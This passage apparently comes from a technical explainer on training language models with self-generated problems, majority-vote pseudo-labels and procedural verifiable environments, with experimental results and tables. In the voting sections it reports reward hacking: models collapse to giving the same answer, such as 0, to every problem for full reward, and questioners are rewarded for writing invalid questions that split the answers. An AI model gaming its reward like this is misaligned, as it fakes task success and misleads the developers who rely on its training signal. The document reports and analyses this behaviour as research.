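2. The questioner trains for five GRPO updates. Its reward for a question is 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, where *s* is the share of the solver's answers that match the pseudo-label. The reward is 1 if five of the ten match, 0.6 if seven do and 0 if all ten do. A penalty for repetition lowers it by the share of the batch with similar wording.
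3. The updated questioner writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each ten times, and the training program keeps those with between three and seven answers that match the pseudo-label.
4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 GRPO updates, with a reward of 1 for every answer that matches the pseudo-label.

R-Zero has no ground truth, so it uses agreement among the answers in place of the pass rate. The questioner is therefore trained to write problems that split the answers evenly, since GRPO's signal is strongest there.

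This works well at first. Over three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 6.49 points to about 50 percent, less than a point below the same model trained on human-written problems with answer keys. Huang and colleagues also trained the model on human-labelled problems after R-Zero, and it scored 2.35 points higher than with the labelled problems alone.

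### How a wrong majority becomes the answer key

Suppose the questioner writes the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3?" Adding the 50 multiples of 2 to the 33 multiples of 3 counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. In six of its ten attempts, the solver does not subtract the overlap and gives 83. Three attempts give 67, and one gives 50.

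The pseudo-label is 83. Because six answers match it, the question passes the filter, and the questioner receives a reward of 0.8 before any penalty. In training, the solver makes five attempts, and perhaps three give 83, which is wrong, and two give 67, which is right. GRPO assigns an advantage of +0.82 to each wrong answer and −1.22 to each right one. With the correct key, the advantages would have been +1.22 for each right answer and −0.82 for each wrong one.

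If each round multiplied the odds of the rewarded answer by four, as in the made-up pool of 1,000 problems, the probability of answering 83 would rise from 60 to 86 percent after one round and 96 percent after two. The probability of answering 67 would fall from 30 to 11 and then 3 percent. The solver might also start to fail to account for the overlap in other counting problems.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct, as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to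 wrong or from wrong to right.

The questions that earn the questioner the most are also those where a vote is least reliable. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the simplest case, a question with two possible answers and a vote among three attempts. If the model is right with probability *p*, the average push toward the right answer in a basic reinforcement learning algorithm is

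*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The last factor would be missing if the model trained on ground truth. It makes the push zero at *p* = 0.5, where the vote is no better than a coin toss, and below 0.5 it makes the push favour the wrong answer. On real mathematics questions, however, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right one can win with less than half of the votes.

As R-Zero's questions became harder, its pseudo-labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues compared the labels for 200 questions from each round with answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Agreement fell from 79 percent in the first round to 69 and then 63 percent.

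But label accuracy alone does not explain when a model starts to decline. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, when 70.6 percent of its labels were correct, while a 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the third round, when only 48.8 percent of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on data it wrote itself also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

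### Voting on problems written by people

Training a model on its own majority votes can ruin it even when people write the problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on existing problems without their answer keys. For every update, the model answered each problem 32 times and received a reward for each answer that matched the majority.

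With training on MATH and a set of old AIME problems, the model's peak accuracy on separate tests was about as high as with ground-truth answers. With training on DAPO-17k, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75 percent of the level that ground-truth training eventually reached. It then collapsed, and the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar collapse.

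A model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the highest possible reward, because all its attempts agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives an example from a 2026 experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. On a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward.

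He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by adjusting the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Even with the most stable settings they found, a 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

The size of the pool mattered more. With 32 or 128 problems from DAPO-17k, training stayed stable for 600 updates, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. Training repeated each problem about 600 times with the pool of 32 and only about 38 times with the pool of 512. A larger pool can cause the collapse when rewards come from votes, although it usually helps or makes little difference when they come from ground truth.

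Ding's explanation is that problems share the model's parameters. Some changes to the parameters affect the answer to one problem, while others, such as a general preference for answering 0, affect every problem. In a pool of *N* problems, a change specific to one problem receives only 1/*N* of the training signal, but a shared change receives signal from all of them. The model therefore settles on separate answers more slowly in a large pool, which gives a shared preference more time to take over. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

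*N* ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²*G*).

Here δ is the size of the random fluctuation that starts the shared preference, λ is how strongly the preference affects each problem, and *G* is larger when the model is less confident at the start. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²*NG* reached about 2.6. If the model initially gives its preferred answer 62 percent of the time, this happens at about 500 problems when λ is 0.1 and about 125 when λ is 0.2.

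These values of λ are only illustrations. In a small Transformer, the type of network used for language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But forecasts based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than predicting that every run would collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the decline. Developers can stop training at the peak, which they can detect with a small set of problems with known answers. They can train on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority answer is more often right. Or they can collect all the votes from the original model before training, so that the labels don't change as the model's answers converge. Fixed labels gave stable training and similar accuracy, but the labels never improve. R-Zero fixes its labels within a round and takes new ones from the updated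 solver in the next, so errors can still build up between rounds.

### What happened to R-Zero's questions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether 200 questions from each of the first five rounds were valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth.

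R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 27.64 percent of the fifth-round questions it kept were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to improve quality, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. But a faulty question can also produce moderate agreement. For example, no triangle has sides of 3, 4 and 8, because the two shorter sides cannot meet. If a question asks for the area of one, some attempts might treat it as a right triangle and answer 6, while others answer 0 or try a formula that fails. Such split answers earn the questioner a high reward, much as joining unrelated claims with "or" did for conjecturers in Lean.

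To measure the harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the original model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other. The model averaged 46.17 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 46.54 percent after training with the invalid questions, and 49.91 percent after training with the repaired ones. The invalid questions cancelled out most of the benefit of the valid ones. The stronger model may also have improved the questions in other ways while repairing them, in which case the 3.4-point difference overstates the harm from invalid questions.

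The questions also became repetitive. Three types made up 59.5 percent of a sample of 200 questions that passed the filter in the fifth round. R-Zero's penalty for repetition did not capture most of this because it groups questions by wording. Questions of the most common type differed in phrasing, notation or numbers, so they fell into 22 separate groups. If a type made up 30 percent of a batch, the penalty for each of its questions would be 0.30 if they were all in one group, but only about 0.014 if they were split evenly among 22.

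R-Zero ran short of varied questions and correct answers, even though its questioner wrote 10,000 candidate questions per round in this experiment. Writing more questions of the same kind would not have fixed either shortage. R-Zero's average score peaked at 49.10 percent in the third round and fell to 34.60 percent by the tenth, 11.57 points below the original model's score.

### Teaching the solver to reject questions

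Li, Huang and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, adds checks for validity and novelty. To train the model to check validity before self-play began, they collected 2,240 questions from R-Zero's first five rounds, and GPT-5.6-Sol labelled each one as valid or invalid and solved the valid ones. They set aside 297 questions for testing and used the rest to train the model to answer valid questions and write INVALID for faulty ones. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a justified rejection, and a penalty of 0.5 for rejecting a valid question.

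During self-play, the solver attempts each new question nine times and may reject it each time. If it rejects the question in more than half of these attempts, the questioner receives a negative reward and the solver doesn't train on that question. Otherwise, the solver makes ten ordinary attempts, and the training program measures their agreement as in R-Zero.

For the novelty check, a frozen copy of the original model compares the question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch. The questioner gets no reward for a question if any of the eight has essentially the same mathematical setup and task. If a share *q* of the batch is of the same type as the question, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − *q*)⁸, which is 43 percent when *q* is 10 percent and 6 percent when *q* is 30 percent.

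R-Quest ended its tenth round at 51.92 percent, 5.75 points above the original model. The table compares it with R-Zero.

| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions in round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions in round 10 | 49.0% | At least 94.5% |
| Share of the five most common types in round 5 | 69.0% | 24.0% |
| Majority answers correct on valid questions in round 10 | 2.06% | 54.69% |
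| Average mathematics score after round 10 | 34.60% | 51.92% |

By the tenth round, R-Zero's solver had deteriorated so much that its majority vote was almost always wrong even on valid questions, so filtering out the invalid ones at that stage would not have fixed the problem. R-Quest's labels were far more accurate, and its score rose even though nearly half of them were wrong.

Removing the validity check made the score collapse in the later rounds, while removing the novelty check led to a gentler decline, with the score staying above the original model's. A stricter novelty check, with 16 comparisons per question instead of eight, made the questions more varied but the solver did worse, perhaps because the check also rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

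R-Quest relied on a stronger outside model, so it does not show that a model can keep improving entirely on its own. The outside model supplied the labels that taught the solver to reject invalid questions, along with answers to about 800 valid ones. These labelled questions made up a tenth of the solver's training data in every round. Training on them before self-play raised the score only from 46.17 to 47.07 percent. Their main effect seems to have been to keep the later questions usable.

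GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the validity of the final questions, so some of R-Quest's advantage on that measure may come from learning this judge's standards. When the solver judged the validity of the 297 test questions after ten rounds, it rejected 86 percent of the invalid ones, but the reported averages imply that it also rejected about 40 percent of the valid ones. Losing valid questions is acceptable when the model can always write more, provided the rejected ones aren't mostly the hard ones.

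### Remembering earlier questions

R-Zero and R-Quest compare new questions only with others in the same batch, so the questioner can reuse an idea from an earlier round. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to look for such repeats in R-Zero's questions. The share that duplicated an earlier question rose from 71 to 84 percent over the run.

R-Diverse stores previous questions and penalizes new ones that resemble them. To compare questions by how they are solved instead of how they are worded, a separate code model translates each one into a short program that would solve it, and another model measures how similar the programs are. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can then count as the same problem as one about cars and wheels. Old questions also make up 30 percent of the solver's training data, so that it doesn't forget them.

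This reduced the share of repeats from 59 to 53 percent. After five rounds of R-Diverse, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.59 percent on mathematics. Without the memory, R-Diverse reached 49.62 percent. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 percent and then dropped to 42.9.

R-Diverse showed a smaller benefit when Li, Huang and colleagues reimplemented it for their comparison. Its best score over five rounds was 49.82 percent, only 0.72 points above R-Zero's. OCNR, which rewards questions that a trained detector classifies as unfamiliar, reached 49.57 percent, and R-Quest reached 51.64 percent. Differences in implementation and grading may explain part of the difference from the original R-Diverse results, but variety alone probably adds less than those results suggest, and a new kind of question still does harm if the solver learns the wrong answer to it.

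Other methods aim to make the vote more reliable. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two. Co-Rewarding checks for agreement across related versions of a question and uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. TTRL-Guard is meant to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervene before a wrong majority becomes established. Both still depend on the model's own answers, so they can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

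### Letting code supply the answers

A loop can invent its own problems and still have ground truth if a computer can work out the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write short Python programs and to solve puzzles about them. Suppose the model writes a program that squares a number and adds up the digits of the result, and chooses 12 as the input. Running the program gives 9, because 12² is 144. This can lead to three kinds of puzzle:

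- Given the program and the input 12, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output 9, find an input that produces it. Any correct input counts, including 3.
- Given several inputs and outputs, along with a short description, write a program that also works on hidden examples.

The training program discards puzzles whose code fails to run, uses unsafe packages or gives different outputs when run twice. The remaining puzzles have definite answers, even if the model is unreliable. For writing a puzzle, the model receives a reward of 1 minus its own success rate at solving it, or zero if it solves the puzzle every time or never.

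Training on these puzzles raised the average score across programming and mathematics benchmarks by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Even with an unlimited supply of correctly labelled puzzles, the smallest model levelled off on tasks like those in training, while the two larger ones continued to improve after 200 updates.

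Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model beat earlier models trained on human-written problems, but it started from a model specialized in code. With the general version as the starting model, Absolute Zero's average works out to about 46.8 percent. Training that general version on 57,000 human-written mathematics problems gave 48.6 percent, and training on 8,500 gave 46.3 percent.

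In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's best average on mathematics was about three points higher than Absolute Zero's, even though only Absolute Zero trained on verified answers. R-Zero practised mathematics directly, while Absolute Zero relied on transfer from code. Absolute Zero's answers are reliable only because it limits itself to questions that a program can settle, which excludes many useful questions in mathematics and science.

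He and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which the model checks answers itself but checking is easy. In Countdown, a solver combines given numbers to reach a target, while a checker only has to do the arithmetic, which illustrates the gap between generating and verifying answers. When 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models graded their own solutions, their grading accuracy dipped after about 200 updates and then recovered, while their solutions kept improving. The base version of the smaller model succeeded with only one of two grading prompts, but a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

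### Larger models and longer runs

The R-Zero, R-Diverse and R-Quest experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Among models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, larger ones declined later. In Li, He and colleagues' experiments, R-Zero's 8-billion-parameter solver had fallen to 53.1 percent after five rounds but was still about four points above its starting score, while the 4-billion-parameter solver was almost back to its starting score. A much larger model might write fewer faulty questions and vote more accurately, so its decline could come much later. But it would also need harder questions to keep learning, and its votes on those might be no more reliable than a small model's votes on easier ones.

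R-Quest's solver trained for only 150 updates (ten rounds of 15), while He and colleagues' most stable voting run collapsed after 1,000. R-Quest had its best score in the last round, so the experiment does not show how long it can keep improving. Li, Huang and colleagues ran the ten-round test on one 4-billion-parameter model.

They also did not repeat the ten rounds with correct answers to every valid question. Doing so would show how much of the eventual limit comes from wrong labels and how much from a lack of variety. For a small model, a stronger one such as GPT-5.6-Sol could supply most of those answers, as it did for R-Quest's initial training. Developers of the strongest models have no better model to use, so they would need people or an external checker to label even the first 2,000 questions.

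## Problems generated by programs

Developers can avoid relying on a model's votes by having an ordinary program write the problems and check the answers. In Absolute Zero, the model wrote a new program for each puzzle. A procedural generator, by contrast, is a program that someone writes once and runs as often as needed with different random numbers. The program that built inequalities for a theorem prover in 2022 was an early example. Researchers now usually pair a generator with its own verifier and call the pair an environment.

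### A grid puzzle

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, give a short example. The program takes a difficulty level *d*, draws a square grid with *d* + 2 rows, and fills it with random digits from 1 to 9. At level 2, it might produce this grid:

```
3 1 6 8
4 9 7 5
2 5 8 6
1 3 2 4
```

The solver must get from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down, with the lowest possible total. Always stepping to the smaller of the two next digits gives 32. The best path goes straight down the left side and then along the bottom, for a total of 19. The verifier finds this answer square by square, because the lowest total for any square is its own digit plus the smaller of the lowest totals for the squares above and to the left.

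Level 2 has 9¹⁶, or nearly two quadrillion, different grids. Level 5, where the grid has 49 squares, has about 6 × 10⁴⁶. The same grid would practically never appear twice in a training run.

A generator that chooses the answer first can also create problems its developers could not solve. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes one environment where the task is to find a route through a network of one-way links that visits every point exactly once. The program puts the points in a random order, links each to the next, and adds random extra links to hide the route. Checking a proposed route is easy, even though finding one in a large network can be extremely slow.

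### Transfer from a hundred generators

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 problem generators covering subjects from algebra and geometry to logic and games. They used it to test whether training on generated problems improves performance on other tasks.

They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy rose in all five categories they tested, by 11.7 points in algebra but only 2.0 in cognition puzzles. In games it rose from zero to 3.3 percent, or about five correct answers out of 150 (three runs of 50 test problems).

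Some of the gains from training on one category and testing on another were much larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8 to 52.9 percent and in geometry from 0.8 to 23.2 percent. Part of this may be due to formatting, since the models quickly learned to present answers as required, and the original model may have scored only 0.8 percent in geometry partly because it did not. Training on algebra or games lowered accuracy by about 2 points on ARC, a set of visual puzzles written out as text.

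The results on outside benchmarks depended on the model. After training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 48.5 to 58.2 percent on MATH, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 45.1 to 46.2 percent. On GSM8K, both gained 0.5 points, less than half the standard error.

### Difficulty that follows the model

A program that generates problems of only one difficulty saturates like any other pool, however many problems it can produce. Stojanovski and colleagues raised the difficulty while training a model to spell words backwards. The model began with three-letter words, and the words became longer each time its performance passed 70 percent over 20 training steps. It learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy than a model trained on words of every length from the start.

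Zeng and colleagues applied the same idea to 400 environments at once. They wrote the environments by hand, drawing on programming competitions, mathematical operations, optimization problems, classical algorithms, logic puzzles and problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Each environment starts at level 0 and adjusts separately:

1. The training program picks an environment at random, then a level at random from that environment's current range.
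2. It counts how many rollouts at the highest level in the range are correct.
3. Once it has enough rollouts to judge, it adds the next level if at least 90 percent were correct. It then restarts the count.
4. When the range would exceed four levels, it drops the easiest.

In the sorting environment, lists have about three numbers at level 0, eight at level 10 and 20 at level 20. The reward is the share of numbers in the right position, raised to the tenth power, so a list of eight with two numbers swapped earns 0.06. Graded rewards like this can provide a training signal even when every rollout is wrong, as long as some are less wrong than others.

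The 90 percent rule is cautious. Once the range covers four levels, about three quarters of the problems come from levels where the model has already reached 90 percent, well above the 50 percent at which GRPO's signal is strongest. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, aim for a chosen success rate instead:

new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (success rate − target rate),

where β sets the speed of adjustment. If the result is 2.3 and the program needs ten problems, it generates seven at level 2 and three at level 3.

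Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive with fixed difficulty by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. With difficulty levels fixed at 0 to 1, the share of informative problems fell to zero, and accuracy levelled off both on the training task and on 50 other environments. With levels from 0 to 100, some problems stayed informative, but most were unsuitable and learning was slow. Levels from 0 to 20 worked better, partly because the test on the training task used the same range. Adaptive difficulty matched or beat the 0 to 20 range without that advantage.

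Choosing a fixed difficulty range is harder with many environments. After 400 steps of training on 256 of them, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 includes all of these levels, but it gave worse results than adaptive difficulty for all four models tested.

Many generators have several settings, and no single one determines difficulty. In Countdown, for example, these include how many numbers the solver receives, how large they are, the target and the operations allowed. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) search through combinations of settings during training. They score each problem by the share of rollouts that fail, or zero if all of them fail. With eight rollouts, a problem solved once scores 0.875 and one solved four times scores 0.5. The search favours combinations with high average scores and finds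 new ones by making small random changes to them.

On a task called Dice, this method scored 71.8, while a baseline that had stopped improving scored 33.3. The test used new settings of the same task, so the result shows how long one generator can stay useful but not whether the skill transfers to other tasks.

### New environments for a stalled model

Zeng and colleagues also tested their environments on the ProRL model, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues had tried to restart with more rollouts. Its progress had stalled after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training on about 136,000 problems. The table compares two ways of continuing the training.

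| Continued training on | GPU hours | Average gain on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |
| The 400 environments | 1,100 | 3.37 points |

The new environments produced almost seven times the gain with less than a third of the compute. The benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and logic, and the environments targeted none of them specifically. The stalled model could therefore still learn, but it was learning little from the old problems. In this respect the evidence is stronger than that from Kim and colleagues' run with fresh problems, because the ProRL model had actually trained on its pool until it stalled.

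The ProRL researchers did the run on the original problems, however, so the two runs probably differed in other training settings. The new environments also introduced graded rewards and adaptive difficulty, either of which could have helped. Liu and colleagues had some success with more rollouts on the original problems, so new problems were not the only way to get this model improving again.

In a second comparison, Zeng and colleagues used identical settings to train two copies of a model that had no previous reinforcement learning on reasoning. They trained one copy on the environments and the other on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The copy trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average, with better results in programming, in logic and on two of the mathematics benchmarks. The two copies did about equally well on the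 AIME.

### Generators written by a model

Zeng and colleagues first tried to have language models write the environments, but the models often produced ambiguous questions, unreliable generators, or verifiers that could not handle the variety of answers. The researchers therefore wrote the environments themselves, which limits how quickly such a collection can grow.

A few months later, He, Weir and colleagues automated the process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They started with about 100 topics, such as graph colouring and time scheduling, and had Claude write eight environments for each. Claude then reviewed the code and the wording, and revised the environments that failed. Finally, it attempted sample problems at five levels of difficulty, and the researchers kept only environments where its success rate fell significantly as the level rose. Of the roughly 800 environments, 418 remained.

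About half of what a model writes may be unusable in other settings too. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, a 2026 study of simulated websites, only 48.6 percent of tasks in unfiltered, model-written environments could be completed. Many of the agent's failures came from faults in the websites, which made the training signal unreliable.

Training on 16,000 problems from the surviving environments raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 65.9 to 75.2 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 logic and common-sense tasks. Accuracy also rose from 82.3 to 91.4 percent on GSM8K and from 9.8 to 14.0 percent on the 2024 AIME. It rose from 11.2 to 14.3 percent on a harder version of BIG-Bench Hard, only slightly above the 13.1 percent a model would score by always giving each task's most common answer.

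The code mattered as much as the problems. The model scored 68.8 percent on BIG-Bench Hard when training checked its answers against ones Claude had worked out in words. The score rose to 74.9 percent, almost the same as with a verifier, when Claude wrote a program to compute the answers. The three methods did not clearly differ on the harder version of the benchmark.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues reduced the risk of bad verifiers by starting from 4,973 competition programming problems, which already had correct solutions. A language model wrote the generators, and several independent solutions had to agree on the answers to the generated problems. This gave 2,739 environments.

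### Running out of kinds of problem

Once a model has learned to solve the grid puzzle square by square, it can learn little from another quadrillion grids except careful arithmetic. Larger grids are harder but need the same method. Xu, Xiao and colleagues argue that learning from any one environment can therefore level off, even if the environment never repeats a problem. Difficulty is also limited, because each problem must fit in the model's prompt. One of their environments stops at lists of 318 numbers.

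Their training program treats environments much as other methods treat individual problems. It trains on 64 environments at a time and replaces one if its difficulty has not risen over the last ten steps, if the model keeps failing it completely, or if it stays at maximum difficulty. Replaced environments return to the pool because the model may be able to learn from them once it has improved.

If models now run out of new kinds of problem rather than new problems, adding environments should help more than adding problems from existing environments. *DeliveryGym* (2026) compares the two for an agent that plans deliveries in simulated cities, with 2,400 attempts in every run. Increasing the number of available tasks in one city from 200 to 144,000 raised the agent's income by 47 percent, but the last 45-fold increase added only 11 percent. Increasing the number of cities from one to eight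 raised income by 61 percent. In the puzzle games of *Witness* (2026), training on fixed levels also improved performance on new levels with the same rules, so the researchers concentrated on varying the rules.

Several groups have varied the number of environments:

| Collection | Number of environments | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVE | 1, 4, 16, 256 | 50 other RLVE environments | Accuracy rose at each step |
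| ReSyn | 25, 100, 400 | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.2%, 69.9%, 75.2% |
| SCALER | 8, 64, 512, 2,739 | Five outside benchmarks | Small gains at each step |
| RACES | 50, 300 | Six outside benchmarks | 50.2%, 50.4% |
| Agent-World | 0 to 1,978 | Four tests of tool use | 18.4% to 38.5%, with slower gains after 500 |

The RLVE result is the clearest support for the objection. All four models did better on unfamiliar environments when they trained on more kinds of environment, even though a single environment already supplied unlimited problems at a suitable difficulty.

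ReSyn's evidence that variety is crucial is weaker than the paper suggests. With the total kept at about 16,000 problems, 25 environments did better than 100. Each result comes from one random selection of environments, so which environments were selected may have mattered as much as how many. Claude had also proposed many of the topics after seeing a problem from each BIG-Bench Hard task. A larger selection would cover more of those topics, so some of its advantage may come from resembling the test.

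Adding more environments can improve scores on outside benchmarks only slightly. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), Xiang, Tang and colleagues used their system, RACES, to train a 4-billion-parameter model that started at 49.2 percent. The first 50 environments added one percentage point, and the next 250 added only 0.2. In *Forge* (2026), training on ten kinds of optimization problem instead of three raised the average on outside tests from 53.0 to 53.6 percent, though the ten-kind run had less than a third as much data per kind. *CUA-Gym* (2026) also reports a modest gain from using 80 computer-use environments instead of ten, in a test where models imitated a teacher rather than learning by reinforcement.

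*Agent-World* (2026) reports larger gains from a larger collection, perhaps because its tests were closer to the training tasks. The collection has 1,978 environments built from databases and software tools based on real services. Half of the average gain came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7 to 47 percent. The researchers also had a model diagnose the agent's weaknesses and write new tasks to address them. On the three tests they reported, a first round of this added 2.5 to 6.8 points to the scores of their 14-billion-parameter agent, and a second added 0.9 to 1.9.

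The kind of new environments can matter more than their number. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model trained on irreversible functions scored 6.0 percent on a test that changed problem length. Training on a mixture that included reversible functions raised the score to 25.2 percent. Adding the same number of irreversible functions instead did not help.

Combining environments can also create new kinds of problem. RACES feeds the output of one environment into another that accepts the same type of data, much as Composition-RL joins two mathematics problems. The resulting problems require the model either to carry out the steps in order or to work out which order would produce a given result. With the same number of training problems, a model trained on 50 combined environments scored 50.8 percent, slightly more than one trained on 300 separate environments, and a model trained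 on 300 combined environments scored 51.9 percent. The run on separate environments peaked early, at about 50.5 percent, even though its training rewards were higher throughout.

### Transfer to mathematics, code and other work

For mathematics alone, ordinary problems can work as well as generated puzzles. Xu, Xiao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each kind with comparable compute. On MATH-500, the model scored 86.2 percent after training on the MATH problems and 84.4 percent after training on SCALER's puzzles. On AMC, a set of harder competition problems, it scored 70.6 percent with MATH and 75.0 percent with SCALER. The average over all five benchmarks, including two broader ones, was 54.3 percent with SCALER, 53.5 percent with RLVE's environments and 52.0 percent with MATH. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, RLVE's environments came last, about a point behind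 MATH.

Xiang and colleagues tested transfer to work that looks much less like a puzzle, using a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Before training | Separate environments | Combined environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 47.2% | 46.9% | 48.8% |
| Following detailed instructions | 70.6% | 69.3% | 74.6% |
| Questions about long documents | 32.5% | 33.7% | 36.0% |
| AIME | 58.5% | 59.8% | 61.7% |

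Training on separate environments slightly lowered two of the four scores, while training on combined environments raised all four. Keeping track of many intermediate results may be useful practice for reading long documents and following instructions. A second 14-billion-parameter model improved on all four tests with either kind of training, but the combined environments again helped more.

Researchers have built similar collections for problems with images, including the 520 environments in *TRON* (2026). *Gym-V* (2026) compared six categories of visual task and found that training on geometry transferred least and made performance worse on some other tasks. It attributes this to the model learning a default strategy that suits the training task and applying it to tasks where it is wrong.

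All of these generators need a program that can check the answer. Zeng and colleagues consider creative writing and open-ended research unsolved cases, because no program can reliably grade the results and it is unclear what setting would make the next task slightly harder.

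## The supply of new hard problems

A generator works only where someone can write a program that sets a task and checks the result. For most other work, developers start from something people have already done and turn it into a task that a model can attempt repeatedly. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026), an article from the open language model developer Open Athena, explains why this is difficult. A reinforcement learning task needs a starting state that developers can restore after every attempt, a statement of what someone wanted, tools for acting, and a grader.

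Pretraining could use documents that people had already put on the web, but everyday work rarely leaves a record of all four parts of a task. Software comes closest, because programmers keep old versions of their code, record bugs as they find them, and save tests that show whether a fix works.

### From 90,000 code changes to 500 tasks

Even in software, few records of past work become usable tasks. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which a model must repair a real fault in an open-source program, and the project's own tests are used to check the repair. The benchmark started with pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects.

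| Stage | Number left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | Over 90,000 | – |
| Candidate tasks | 11,407 | The project never accepted the change, or it had no linked report of a fault or no changed test |
| Runnable tasks | 2,294 | The old version of the software would not build or run properly |

About one pull request in 40 became a runnable task, and many of those tasks were faulty. OpenAI later hired 93 experienced Python developers to review a random sample of 1,699 tasks. They flagged more than two thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to Hall, a later audit found that about a sixth of those 500 were broken too. The auditors looked only at a subset that already seemed problematic, so the rest may include more faulty tasks.

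If OpenAI had reviewed all 2,294 tasks and accepted the same share, it would have kept about 675. Removing a sixth of those leaves roughly 560, or one sound task for every 160 pull requests.

A low yield can still give a large supply, because there are far more than 12 software projects. Developers can also train on tasks that would be too flawed for a benchmark, as long as the tests usually separate good repairs from bad ones. But the kinds of faults the reviewers found also distort training. If a test rejects correct repairs, the model fails every time and the task looks too hard, much like the math problems with wrong answer keys in rStar-Math.

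### What larger pools contain

Much larger pools are now available. In July 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that provides infrastructure for training agents, released about 365,000 tasks, described in *Scaling Agentic RL*. About 198,000 involve software engineering, 28,600 involve using the command line, and 137,600 are research questions that require searching. Prime Intellect assembled the tasks from 23 existing collections and put them into a common format, so the release made existing problems easier to use but added few or no new ones.

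Some of the collections avoid the losses that occurred with SWE-bench. The largest, SWE-smith, inserts faults into working software and keeps the tests that catch them. It supplies 83,519 tasks, or 42 percent of the software total. Another, SWE-rebench-V2, continues to collect recent pull requests in 20 programming languages, so it can grow as people write more software.

Prime Intellect checked that the tests in several of the software collections failed on the unchanged code and passed after the original programmer's repair. It repeated the checks to find tasks whose results varied from run to run.

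| Collection | Tasks before checks | Tasks kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |

Together, these collections shrank from about 66,000 tasks to 34,600. Most of the loss came from SWE-rebench-V2, where Prime Intellect dropped entire programming languages because the stored copies of the software were broken. Repairing those copies could presumably recover some of the tasks. The total of 365,000 still counts SWE-rebench-V2 and Multi-SWE at their original sizes, so it includes about 28,000 tasks that did not pass.

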